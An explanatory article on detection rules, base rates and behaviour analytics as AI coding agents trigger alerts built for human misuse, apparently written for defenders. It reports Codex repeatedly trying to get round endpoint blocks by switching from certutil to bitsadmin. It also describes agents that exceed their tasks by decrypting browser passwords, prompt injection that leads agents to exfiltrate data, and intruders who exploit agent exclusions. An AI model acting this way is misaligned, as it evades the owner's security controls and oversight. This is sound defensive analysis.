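# Detecting misuse by AI agents with behavioural rules whose base rates shift over time

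## Behavioural detection rules and the kinds of agent misuse

A behavioural detection rule is a test that security software applies to records of activity on a computer. It detects an act, such as reading the passwords stored in a web browser, whoever performs it and with whatever tool, whereas a traditional virus signature recognises one particular malicious file. When a record matches the rule, the software raises an alert, and the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts, has to work out whether anything is wrong.

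Many of these rules assume that legitimate human users rarely take a particular action, so anyone who takes it is worth investigating. These are rare-action rules, or tripwire rules. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to do next, make this assumption less reliable. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) reports from Windows telemetry that coding agents now trigger rules that once fired almost only on malicious activity. Sophos, which sells the security product in question, adds that the shift "is not large yet".

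### From a process to an alert

Suppose the program certutil starts on a company laptop. Certutil comes with Windows, and administrators use it to manage digital certificates. Its `-encode` option rewrites any file as Base64, a plain-text form made of letters, digits and a few symbols. This is useful for pasting a certificate into a configuration file, but a thief can also use it to disguise a document so that a filter inspecting outgoing traffic no longer recognises it as one.

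The event leaves a usable trace only if a tool logs it. Sysmon, a free monitoring tool, is a common choice. According to Microsoft's documentation, it records each new process with the full command line and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the program file. EventSentry's *Event ID 1*, a reference page for the same record, lists other fields, including the program's path, the name compiled into it, the user account, and the parent program that started it, but no field gives the reason for the command.

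The laptop sends the record to a SIEM (security information and event management system), a central store for logs from many machines. The SIEM runs each rule as a standing query over incoming records and puts an alert in an analyst's queue when a rule matches. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software instead watches processes on the laptop itself and can block one immediately.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 per cent corresponded to true attacks. Another 49 per cent correctly matched a rule, but the activity turned out to have a business justification, so the analyst had nothing to act on.

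### The certutil rule, part by part

Sigma is an open text format for detection rules. SigmaHQ, the project that maintains the main public collection, offers more than 3,000 of them, and a converter translates each into the query language of whichever SIEM an organisation runs. Roth, Ribeiro and Bencherchali (2019), in *File Encoded To Base64 Via Certutil.EXE*, wrote the one that covers the event above. It applies only to process-creation records from Windows machines, and its logic comes to this:

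```
(program path ends in \certutil.exe
   OR original file name is CertUtil.exe)
AND command line contains -encode
```

The first half of the rule identifies the program by its path and by the original name stored inside the file, because an attacker who copies certutil under another name changes the path but normally not the original name. The second half looks for the option. Sigma calls each half a selection, and a condition line at the end requires both. A modifier extends the match to other ways of typing the dash. ManageEngine's *File Encoded To Base64 Via Certutil.EXE*, a commercial version of the rule, lists five. It also shows the thirteen fields that the analyst receives, including the machine, the account, the command line and the parent program.

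A standard Sigma rule evaluates each record alone, without counting or memory, as Dhananjeyan and U explain (the format gained separate correlation rules in August 2024). The rule matches the hundredth encoding of the day exactly as it matched the first, whether the file is a test certificate or full of customer data.

Roth and colleagues rate the rule "medium". According to the documentation of a Sigma software library on docs.rs, analysts should review medium events by hand fairly often, a high event should trigger an internal alert and a prompt review, and "critical" is only for cases where an incident is almost certain. The level therefore reflects a guess about likelihood as well as harm. Whoever made that guess had human users in mind, since the rule dates from February 2019 and was last modified in March 2024, before coding agents became common on office laptops.

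The rule's text also includes a warning that legitimate encoding will cause some false positives, and advice to add filters. Such a filter is an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a stated circumstance. Exclusions tend to accumulate over the years.

Another way to reduce noise is to narrow the rule. detection.fyi's *File In Suspicious Location Encoded To Base64 Via Certutil.EXE* also requires the command line to mention a folder that the rule treats as suspicious, such as the desktop or a temporary folder. Its level is high, and its entry for false positives reads only "Unknown". The extra condition helps as long as legitimate software seldom encodes files in those folders, but that may change. In one case from Sophos, the coding tool Cursor ran a script in PowerShell, Windows' command language, from a temporary folder. The command was different, but the rule's assumption would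 fail if coding tools also often encoded files in such folders.

### Known-bad patterns, rare actions and baselines

The certutil rule is a rare-action rule, and two other designs could cover the same theft. One looks for a known-bad pattern specific to a particular attacker. The certutil rule's references include a report on BabyShark, malware used to target US national security think tanks, and a known-bad rule would look for the hash of a BabyShark file or the address of its server. SigmaHQ files such rules under emerging threats, apart from its generic rules, which target a behaviour regardless of the attacker. A harmless agent will almost never match a BabyShark hash, so the use of agents leaves this design largely unaffected. Its long-known weakness is that the rule stops matching when the attacker changes the file.

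The other design flags departures from a baseline, a learned description of what is normal for a user, machine or group. Products that do this are called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). The simplest version needs no statistics. For example, *Rules classification*, in the documentation for the security monitoring platform Wazuh, has a class for "first time seen" events, such as a user's first login. For certutil, the equivalent test would be whether this accountant's laptop had ever run the program before.

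A rare-action rule also has a baseline, in a sense, which is its author's belief about what users in general do. That baseline stays fixed until somebody edits the rule, whereas a learned baseline can follow a change in behaviour, which is an advantage when the change is harmless and a risk when it isn't.

Teams also have to choose which baseline to use for agents. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, Sharad argues that a team that judges agents by human standards risks many false positives, while one that treats them as ordinary automation risks missing the anomaly. The mechanism is plausible, but Sharad gives no data, and he was writing for Splunk, an analytics vendor, in a post that advertises its training sessions.

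### Where the idea came from

Watching for unusual behaviour began on mainframes. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed reusing the audit records that computer centres already collected for accounting. A program could use these records to work out "normal" ranges for each user's hours, connection time and volume of data. The firm's prototype ran once a day and put each session through two tests. The first used absolute limits, which the firm had set from statistics across many users. The second compared the session with the history of similar sessions and reported any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. The report describes this as the five per cent range, but for a normal distribution it is nearer one per cent. The report also proposed an alert whenever a job touched a set of files not seen before, as Wazuh's "first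 time seen" check does four decades later.

The same report distinguished three kinds of internal threat. A masquerader uses someone else's identity and password, and should show up as extra activity on top of the real owner's. A legitimate user who abuses his own access is harder to detect, because his records need not look abnormal. A clandestine user controls the machine and can evade the logging. James P. Anderson Co. also recognised that work at odd hours reveals nothing if a user normally works at any hour of any day, a limit that matters a good deal for agents.

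Dorothy Denning turned the approach into a general model in 1987. In her model, the system keeps a profile for each user, compares every new audit record with the matching profile, updates the profile and reports anomalies. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Jackson, Stallings and colleagues built a prototype that compared weekly user profiles with rules written by experts. Lunt (1988) argued in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection* that such systems are needed because no combination of technologies can stop legitimate users from abusing their authority, which leaves auditing as the last line of defence.

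### Agents and the accounts they use

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an AI agent as software that meets three criteria: it connects to a language model, either over the internet or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are commercial examples, but a home-made script of a few dozen lines also qualifies.

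An agent on a laptop normally runs with the privileges of the employee who started it, so the user field in the log holds the employee's name whether the employee or the agent issued the command. A sponsored post published in 2026 by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls this an attribution gap and says the gap makes it difficult or impossible to enforce limits on what each agent may do.

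The parent-program field is of limited help in identifying an agent. Sophos traced a case in which Claude Code used a browser-automation add-on. The chain ran from the bash shell through browse.exe and node.exe to PowerShell, which decrypted browser data. The PowerShell record lists node.exe, an ordinary program for running JavaScript, as the parent, so a rule that tests only that record can't identify the agent several steps further up. EDR software can find the agent by reconstructing the whole chain.

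A contracted agent is an agent or worker that an outside firm supplies to act inside the organisation's systems. It usually signs in with an account issued by the organisation, either in the name of one of the firm's workers or as a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The organisation can tell from the account which firm to contact, but not whether a human or a model was at work, and the instructions behind the action may be stored on the outside firm's systems. Some agents leave no trace on the laptop. GitHub's cloud coding agent, as Canale and Soulis point out, edits files and runs tests in a remote environment.

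### Four situations behind one log line

If an agent caused the certutil event, the most ordinary explanation is that it was doing permitted work. For example, a developer may have asked it to embed a certificate in a configuration file, and it picked certutil. Sophos recorded a similar case, in which OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org with certutil. The endpoint software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations, then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that intruders often use for downloads, which the software also blocked.

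An agent can also exceed its task with no hostile party involved. For example, an agent asked to repair a failing login test might decrypt the browser's saved passwords to get a working session. Security frameworks list the underlying risk as "excessive agency". Such misuse can be hard to distinguish from permitted work, and the Codex episode is a borderline case. Sophos treats it as benign, and the installer was legitimate, but the agent was working around a security control, which some employers would consider a violation whatever the file. Misuse means use beyond what the owner permits, so whether the episode counts depends on the owner's policy. Sophos closes its analysis by asking what agents should be allowed to do.

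Hostile text can produce the same line. A web page or a tool's description contains instructions, the model follows them as though they came from the user, and the agent encodes a file to send it out. This is usually called indirect prompt injection, and Canale and Soulis cite benchmarks in which agents with tools followed injected instructions in a substantial share of cases. As with the masquerader of 1980, an outsider acts through a legitimate identity, but without stealing a password.

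Misuse can also come from the person in charge of the agent, either an employee who means to take data or an intruder who has broken in and is running agents. In a separate security report, Sophos (2026) describes an intruder who ran about a dozen agents inside a customer's network to write and test attacks on security software.

The program, its options, the account and the parent process may be the same in all of these cases. To tell them apart, an analyst needs the instructions the agent received, the text it read while working, or knowledge of where the encoded file went next. The distinction matters because the cases need very different responses. Permitted work needs no response, or perhaps an exclusion from the rule. An agent that overreaches needs tighter permissions. After an injection, somebody has to find the hostile text and check what else has read it. An intruder calls for locked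 accounts and a full investigation.

### Two meanings of "base rate"

Security writing uses "base rate" for two different quantities. The attack base rate is the share of all events, or of machine-days, that involve real misuse. The benign firing rate is how often a rule fires on legitimate activity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alert is true depends on both, so it can fall when the benign firing rate rises, even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change.

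Agents mainly change how often rules fire on benign activity. This has happened with two Sophos rules, though the attackers' behaviour did not change. Sophos wrote one to stop password theft by detecting programs that decrypt browser credentials. The browser add-on described above now triggers it during routine automation. The other rule is more than five years old and targets a string-formatting trick that attackers used to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents write PowerShell in a similar style, and Sophos has already had to adjust the rule.

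The base rate of attacks may rise too. Prompt injection gives attackers a new way in, and the intruder with a dozen agents did in a few days what Sophos estimates would have taken a person weeks. On its own, a rise in attacks would make an alert more likely to be true. The worry about rare-action rules is that they will also produce more false alerts, because agents generate legitimate activity every working day and a popular add-on can bring the same unusual command to many machines at once. Within a single company, a rule can lose most of its value among developers within weeks of a new tool's arrival but remain reliable in an accounts department where nobody uses agents.

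## How the frequency of an action decides what an alert is worth

Precision is the share of a rule's alerts that are true. To calculate it, take one machine on one day as the unit. Misuse occurs on a share p of machine-days (the attack base rate) and the rule catches a share r of it (recall), so p × r of all machine-days bring a true alert. The remaining 1 − p are innocent, and the rule fires on a share f of those (the benign firing rate). Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives Bayes' rule:

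```
precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)
```

Misuse is rare, so 1 − p is close to 1, and the share of alerts that are false depends on how f, the false-alarm rate, compares with p × r, the rate of true alerts. If misuse occurs on one machine-day in 100,000 and a rule fires wrongly on one in 1,000, about 99 of every 100 alerts will be false, even if the rule catches every case.

People often get such questions wrong because they look at the test's accuracy and forget p, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because the 1 per cent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber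 all the sick people.

### How low the false alarm rate has to be

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to a hypothetical installation with a few tens of Unix workstations and a couple of dozen users, which produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion and p is 2 in 100,000.

If the detector fires on one innocent record in 100,000 and catches every intrusion, 66 per cent of its alerts are true. (The 1999 paper misprints this as 0.66 per cent, and the journal version corrects it.) If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions, 58 per cent of its alerts are still true. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are true, even when the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 ten-record events a day, so this rate means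 100 false alarms a day against at most two true ones. He concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that it needs a false alarm rate below about 1 in 100,000 per event.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in its 2000 journal version, compared this requirement with published test results. The best signature-based detector came close to meeting it. The anomaly detectors he placed among the low performers had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. For several systems, only between one in ten and one in 1,000 alarms would have been true.

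Even the good results may have overstated how well the detectors worked. The largest test was an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and export rules kept Axelsson from examining its data. He suspected that the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic. If so, the detectors were never tested on harmless behaviour that was new to them, which is what a coding agent produces.

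In the 1999 paper, Axelsson nearly predicted the agent problem. He warns designers against any rule that might fire on benign activity, including activity "perhaps not even known at the time of making the policy", because a system with fixed policies can't adapt when behaviour changes. He had already seen commercial products that relied on ad hoc patterns, and he expected new traffic to disrupt them.

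*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models for detecting malicious use of legitimate system tools such as certutil. The models produced far more false positives than their developers expected, which the developers traced to the base-rate fallacy. They recommend not using such a model to raise alerts directly, or at least filtering its output, for example with a list of allowed commands, before it reaches an analyst. They also warn that tightening the model too far risks missing real attacks.

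Published false alarm rates are not always comparable, because papers define the term differently. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that some use it for the share of benign events that trigger an alert, others for the share of alerts that are false, and others for the share of attacks missed. For Axelsson's detector with 70 per cent recall, these would be 0.001, 42 and 30 per cent respectively. Erbacher also rejects plain accuracy as a measure, because correctly ignored benign events far outnumber all other outcomes. In Axelsson's installation, a detector that never fired would classify 99.998 per cent of the records correctly.

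### The likelihood ratio and the cost of mistakes

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that an alert is true equal the odds of misuse before the alert, p / (1 − p), multiplied by r / f. The ratio r / f is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how many times more likely the rule is to fire on misuse than on legitimate activity. For Axelsson's 70 per cent detector, it is 70,000. Multiplying this by prior odds of about 2 in 100,000 gives odds of 1.4 to 1, which is the same 58 per cent probability as before.

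Axelsson based the precision a detector needs on how many false alarms people will put up with. He treated 50 per cent false alarms as about the most a security officer could tolerate, and thought even this was generous, judging by research on operators in power stations, mills and ships. He knew of no experiments on the question in computer security.

Another answer comes from costs. Responding to an alert makes sense if the expected loss from ignoring it is larger than the expected waste from chasing it, which is the case when

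```
r / f  >  (1 − p) / p  ×  (cost of a false alert / cost of a miss)
```

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, derive an equivalent rule, which gives the range of attack base rates where acting on a detector's alarms costs less than ignoring them. The cost of a false alert includes the responder's time and the slowdown for users during the investigation, and the cost of a miss covers the damage the intruder does while undetected, including the cost of restoring the system. In their main example, a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alert. They took the base rate from the DARPA test, which had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions, or 6.52 in 100,000.

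With those figures, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 31. At its best setting, the detector in the example catches 72 per cent of intrusions and fires on 15 in 100,000 innocent sessions, which gives a ratio of 4,800. Only about 24 per cent of its alerts would be true, but acting on them is clearly worthwhile because the break-even precision at this cost ratio is 1 in 501, or 0.2 per cent.

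That is far from Axelsson's 50 per cent. I think the two standards mostly serve different purposes, since the cost rule applies to one alert at a time and Axelsson was worried about how a stream of false alerts affects the person reading them.

*Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (Gu, Fogla and colleagues, 2006) makes the related objection that the cost ratio is subjective and that it varies, because the relative cost of another false alarm changes with the number of false alarms and missed attacks. The paper also shows that if the cost of a miss is low enough, ignoring every alert minimises total cost however good the detector is, and if the cost is high enough, treating everything as an intrusion does.

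Their alternative measures how much the detector's output reduces the initial uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion, as a proportion of that uncertainty. Two of their examples have a base rate of 1 in 100,000. One detector misses 1 per cent of intrusions and fires on 0.2 per cent of innocent events, while the other misses 30 per cent and fires on 0.1 per cent. The second has the higher precision, 0.7 per cent against 0.49 per cent, but Gu and colleagues' measure scores the first higher, at 0.49 against 0.34. This is a useful warning against choosing rules by precision alone. However, any single score has to weigh misses against false alarms, and this one fixes their relative weight regardless of how much harm each does to the organisation.

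### An invented fleet of 10,000 laptops

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 10,000 laptops and a rule that fires when a program decrypts saved browser passwords. Real misuse happens once every 20 days, and the rule catches 80 per cent of it, which gives 0.04 true alerts a day. Legitimate activity sets off the rule on one machine-day in 100,000, or 0.1 times a day across the fleet. Analysts therefore see 0.14 alerts a day, or about one a week. The rule's precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 0.04 / 0.14, or 29 per cent.

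Then 1,000 developers receive a coding agent that decrypts browser passwords during permitted work, once per 100 machine-days. (Real agents may do this more or less often, and endpoint telemetry gives some idea of the rates.) This adds 10 false alerts a day, and precision falls to 0.04 / 10.14, or 0.4 per cent. Recall is still 80 per cent, so the rule would perform as well as before if the security team tested it by simulating a theft. But analysts now have to read about 250 alerts to find one real case.

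Even a rollout of agents to ten laptops would add 0.1 false alerts a day, as many as the whole fleet produced before, and lower precision to 17 per cent.

The likelihood ratio has fallen from 80,000 to about 790. Whether the rule's alerts are still worth reading depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alert. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the ratio has to exceed 400, and the rule passes. If it is only 100 times as bad, the ratio has to exceed 2,000, and the rule fails. Ten false alerts a day may also be more than the team's analysts have time to read.

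The obvious fix is to exclude processes that an agent started. If no misuse runs through agents, this restores the original 29 per cent. If half of the misuse runs through agents, the rule loses half of its true alerts along with the false alerts that agents cause.

| Situation | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Misuse caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 0.04 | 0.1 | 29% | 80% |
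| Agents on 1,000 laptops | 0.04 | 10.1 | 0.4% | 80% |
| Agent processes exempt, no misuse through agents | 0.04 | 0.1 | 29% | 80% |
| Agent processes exempt, half of misuse through agents | 0.02 | 0.1 | 17% | 40% |

The last two rows would be hard to tell apart in practice. Analysts find a real case every 25 days in one and every 50 days in the other, so it could take many months to notice the difference. The share of misuse that runs through agents may also change, because an intruder who learns of the exclusion has a good reason to work through an agent.

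Lost recall can matter more than it appears from the table. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* finds that a detector benefits a firm only if the detector's detection rate exceeds a critical value, and that a poorly configured detector can leave the firm worse off than no detector would. An exclusion that halves recall could push a rule below that value even though the alert queue looks much better.

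### More attacks, new behaviour or a new mix

Precision can change when the number of attacks changes. If misuse in the invented company had doubled before the agents arrived, precision would have risen from 29 to 44 per cent. The likelihood ratio would have stayed the same, because the rule would still separate misuse from ordinary work equally well, and the bar in the cost rule would have fallen by half. With the agents in place, the rule's benign firing rate is a hundred times higher, so the same doubling only raises precision from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent.

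An alert's worth can also change because legitimate software starts to behave differently. Suppose that after an update from its developer, the agent decrypts passwords twice per 100 machine-days. False alerts from agents rise from 10 to 20 a day, and the likelihood ratio roughly halves. Unlike a change in the number of attacks, this affects only rules that look for that action.

Or suppose the only change is who does the work. The company gives the same agent, without the update, to another 1,000 developers. Agents again trigger 20 false alerts a day, although no human or agent behaves differently from last month.

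The update and the larger rollout have the same effect on the daily alert count, but only the update doubles the count per agent laptop. That count is worth checking because the two causes need different fixes. After an update, somebody should find out what the new version does and perhaps rewrite the rule. After a larger rollout, the team should expect the noise to keep growing with the number of agents, and should judge agent and non-agent activity separately.

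Precision also differs greatly between machines, which the fleet-wide figure of 0.4 per cent doesn't show. If misuse is spread evenly over the laptops, precision is still 29 per cent for alerts from the 9,000 without agents, but about 0.04 per cent for alerts from the 1,000 with them. A method that re-estimates one threshold for the whole company would miss this difference, and might come to treat password decryption in the accounts department as normal because developers' agents do it every day.

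### Why a yes-or-no rule can't be turned down

Many detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which the score triggers an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the benign firing rate across all possible thresholds.

Ulvila and Gaffney's main detector had five settings. The strictest caught 60 per cent of attacks with 2 false alarms per 100,000 sessions, and the loosest caught 72 per cent with 15. An operator who learns that attacks are rarer than expected can move to a stricter setting. In their example, which uses a cost ratio of 500, the strictest setting is best when the base rate is between about 7 in 100 million and one in a million. Below that range, the operator should ignore the detector.

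The certutil rule has no such scale. Its two conditions either hold or they don't, so it occupies a single point on the plot. When agents make the rule fire more often on benign activity, the point moves toward more false alarms, and no setting moves it back. The team can only keep the rule, switch it off or edit it.

Reading only some of the alerts doesn't help either. Axelsson points out that a detector that decides partly at random can reach any point on the straight line between two other detectors, one of which can be a detector that never fires. If the invented company's analysts read a random tenth of the alerts, they would face about one false alert a day but catch only 8 per cent of misuse, and precision would still be 0.4 per cent.

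Editing a rule can do better because the edited rule has its own recall and benign firing rate. Adding a condition, such as the suspicious folder in the narrower certutil rule, helps if it removes a larger share of false alerts than of true ones. Another way to get a threshold is to combine several yes-or-no rules into a score, for instance by giving more weight to rules that rarely fire.

### What knowing about the agent can recover

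Conditioning on agent identity means judging how unusual an action is for that kind of actor instead of for the whole company. This splits the alerts into two queues, one for agents and one for everyone else. When half of the misuse runs through agents, the non-agent queue has a precision of 17 per cent and needs no further changes. The agent queue receives 0.02 true alerts and 10 false ones a day, so its precision is 0.2 per cent. Knowing that an agent was responsible doesn't help to separate the true alerts from the false ones in that queue, since these agents ordinarily decrypt passwords.

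To make the agent queue useful, analysts need another fact that distinguishes misuse from permitted work. In the invented example, suppose that in 80 per cent of misuse cases, but only 1 per cent of permitted ones, the agent then sends data to an address it has never contacted before. A rule that requires both acts would produce 0.016 true and 0.1 false alerts a day, a precision of 14 per cent. The two queues together would catch 72 per cent of misuse, against 80 per cent originally, with about one alert every four days. Unlike the exclusion, this approach still detects most of the misuse that runs through agents.

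All this depends on identifying agents very reliably. If the software fails to label one agent process in a hundred, 0.1 false alerts a day return to the non-agent queue. When no misuse runs through agents, this alone lowers precision from 29 to 17 per cent. If the rule excludes agents, the opposite error is worse for security, because a malicious script mistaken for an agent triggers no alert.

Behaviour may be a poor way to identify agents. In a controlled test by Canale and Soulis, behavioural rules for recognising agents flagged 4 of 9 harmless programs, while a detector that also checked which remote service each program contacted flagged none. They caution that precision in such a test depends on how many lookalikes the testers include, which follows from Bayes' rule.

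### Does the result depend on what you count?

Axelsson admitted that his unit of ten audit records was somewhat arbitrary, so the whole problem may seem to come from dividing a few intrusions by a very large number of records.

Measuring by event or by machine-day doesn't change what an alert is worth, as long as every rate uses the same unit. Suppose an installation has 40 machines, each producing 2,500 events a day, and two intrusions a day hit different machines. The attack base rate is 5 per cent of machine-days, which looks far more favourable than 2 in 100,000 events. But a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per event also rises, to about 2.5 per cent per machine-day. If the detector catches both intrusions, precision is still about two thirds, because the security officer sees two true alerts and about one false one a day.

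Mixing units causes problems. Ulvila and Gaffney mention that John McHugh, in a critique of the DARPA evaluation, questioned the use of ROC curves when detectors count different things. The unit also matters if it changes how many separate verdicts analysts have to check. Erbacher took an organisation that received 2.5 terabytes of network traffic a day, assumed that a detector wrongly flags 0.37 per cent of packets, and allowed each analyst 12 alerts an hour. That gives about 443,000 false alerts an hour, which would require roughly 37,000 analysts on every shift. No SOC would be staffed this way, and Erbacher notes that counting by session is less of a problem and that software could discard repeated alerts. The calculation is best read as a warning against quoting a false alarm rate without the number of decisions it applies to.

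It is harder to decide what counts as a true alert, and precision depends on that decision. Axelsson called his base rates subjective and asked for measurements. Yang, Chen and colleagues supply some in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, using 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Axelsson had assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day. The centre recorded 11 successful attacks in about four years, while at least 27 per cent of its alerts concerned failed attempts. Precision is therefore at least 27 per cent if attempts count as true, but only 0.01 per cent, the figure Dhananjeyan and U cite, if the attack must succeed.

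The 0.01 per cent figure is an average over alerts, not attacks, and corresponds to about 11,600 alerts. The network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 attacks. In one of the other seven, an intruder who broke in through a misconfigured database set off 1,069 alerts of a single type from one server. The figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network and exclude alerts from the computers themselves, so other organisations should not expect the same percentages.

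The definition matters just as much for agents. If the invented company decided that its coding agents must never decrypt browser passwords, the 10 extra alerts a day would all be true positives and precision would be close to 100 per cent, even though activity on the laptops had not changed. The problem would then be the agents' behaviour rather than the rule.

### Waiting for a second signal

Axelsson's calculation treats each event on its own, but a security team can also wait to see what happens next. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) note that hackers are so rare among users that a user who sets off a good detector may still be more likely innocent than not. Because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, they calculate how long a firm should wait after a signal before it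 acts.

Because the best policy is difficult to implement in many situations, the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, it behaved much like the best policy and did better than acting on Bayes' rule alone or after a fixed number of signals. The simulated users were human, so how well the policies would work with agents is an open question.

A second signal is attractive because independent likelihood ratios multiply. Ulvila and Gaffney combine two intrusion detectors. One catches 72 per cent of intrusions and raises 15 false alarms per 100,000 sessions, while the weaker one catches 52 per cent and raises 100. If the operator acts only when both fire, false alarms fall to 15 per 100 million sessions, but recall falls to 37 per cent. At their cost ratio of 500, requiring both is better only if the base rate is below about 2 in 10 million. At the base rate of the DARPA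 test, acting when either detector fires is better, because misses are so costly.

An agent's suspicious signals may well not be independent of one another, because one permitted task can produce a series of them, as Codex's repeated attempts to download an installer showed. Suppose an alert in the invented fleet required the same laptop to trigger the rule on two consecutive days. If agents triggered the rule independently each day, only 1 per cent of the ten laptops that triggered it today would do so again tomorrow, leaving 0.1 false alerts a day. Precision would then return to 29 per cent, provided that intruders always repeated the act. But if half of the agents on those ten laptops repeated the act because they were still working on the same task, there would be 5 false alerts a day and precision would stay below 1 per cent.

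An intruder may also need the passwords only once, and can use them long before the same rule fires again. Checking a different kind of evidence from the same few minutes, such as where the program sent the data, is more useful than waiting for a second alert.

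## Personal baselines, insider-threat detection and moving thresholds

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) compares activity on each laptop with that laptop's own baseline, so decrypting passwords can raise an alert on an accountant's laptop but not on a developer's. Vendors now sell UEBA for AI agents too, although it was developed for monitoring people, who tend to keep one account and one job for months at a time.

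### From a log to a risk score

A UEBA system first turns raw logs into features, the quantities it tracks for each account. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a design with 16 kinds of baseline. Many are lists of what an account has used before, such as a person's devices and datasets, or the network destinations of an automated job. Others record volumes, such as the amount of data read, and one records a person's usual working hours.

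The system then monitors behaviour for a while without alerting. According to *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a 2026 white paper from the UEBA vendor Exabeam, a baseline usually takes about 14 days to form. Some of Exabeam's rules need 7 or 28 days, and others need no history.

The system then scores new activity. For a list, it checks whether an item is new, as Wazuh does for a user's first login. For a volume, it usually calculates a z-score, the number of standard deviations between today's value and the account's mean. If an employee's account starts an average of 10 PowerShell processes a day, with a standard deviation of 2, a day with 17 processes has a z-score of 3.5.

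The system also needs a threshold, and even a personal threshold can produce many false alerts. If daily counts followed a normal distribution, a z-score above 3 would occur by chance about once in 740 days. The invented company, testing 16 volumes on each of its 10,000 laptops, would then get about 216 false alerts a day. The true figure would probably be higher, because real activity tends to have more extreme days than a normal distribution.

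An account's own history is also a poor guide when its owner starts a new project, so many designs add a comparison with similar people. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe how Google does this. Facade, which the company has used since 2018, describes an employee by the people he or she meets, reviews code with, or shares a manager or cost centre with. It describes a document by the people who have opened it before. Its model learns to rank events by a ratio that statisticians call lift:

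```
lift = P(action, given this kind of employee) / P(action)
```

An action's lift is its rate among people in the same role divided by its rate across the company, and a low lift is suspicious. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a company's database queries reads the payroll table, but one in ten of the payroll clerks' queries does. The lift for a clerk is 100. If only one in 100,000 of the engineers' queries reads the table, the lift for an engineer is 0.01. An action that is rare across the company can therefore be normal for the person who took it, but a company-wide tripwire rule treats the action the same whoever took it.

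The last step combines the scores. Exabeam's product opens a case for analysts when several detections fall within a set period and together exceed a risk threshold. Adding up the scores for every action would inflate the totals of busy accounts, so Facade groups similar actions and adds only the highest score from each group. Fifty near-identical downloads then count about as much as one. This should work well for monitoring agents, which often retry a failed step many times.

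### Why insiders led to this design

*Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) defines malicious insiders as current or former employees, or trusted partners, who abuse access that the organisation authorised. Because the login is genuine and the permissions allow the act, neither gives the security team anything to detect. The team can only compare the act with what that person and their colleagues usually do. An AI agent that exceeds its task or follows injected instructions presents much the same problem, since it also holds valid permissions.

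The comparison fails if the theft resembles normal work. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade's main limitation is that it can't detect an employee who takes sensitive files directly relevant to his or her work. James P. Anderson Co. had the same difficulty detecting misuse by legitimate users in 1980. The equivalent for agents is a coding agent that normally reads the whole source repository and one day sends part of it elsewhere. A baseline of files read wouldn't reveal the theft, although a baseline of network destinations might.

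### How well does it find them?

Most published tests use Carnegie Mellon University's synthetic CERT data, which Glasser and Lindauer generated for a DARPA programme. Their software simulated the logs of a large organisation over 500 days, using models of friendships, interests and job satisfaction, and then added scripted threats developed with counter-intelligence experts. In one script, an employee whose group has suffered heavy layoffs becomes less punctual and uploads documents to Dropbox.

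They acknowledge that such data can confirm that a detector finds the users who copy files to USB drives most often, but can't show that those users are more likely to be malicious. At best, they write, a good result confirms that a detector finds threats consistent with the data producers' own models of malicious and normal behaviour.

The data also contain unusually many malicious insiders. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 70 among the 1,000 employees in version 4.2. Their abnormal acts number 7,316 out of about 32.8 million, or about one in 4,500. The data contain no AI agents and, according to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), predate language models and lack chat threads and pull requests.

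Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data but 0.83 on a newer simulated dataset, according to the newer dataset's project page, *Dataset and Source Code*. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The accompanying paper, *Chimera* (2025), argues that without realistic data, detectors often have high false alarm rates and generalise poorly to other workplaces. Its data come from language models playing employees, so the lower score was not measured in a real workplace either.

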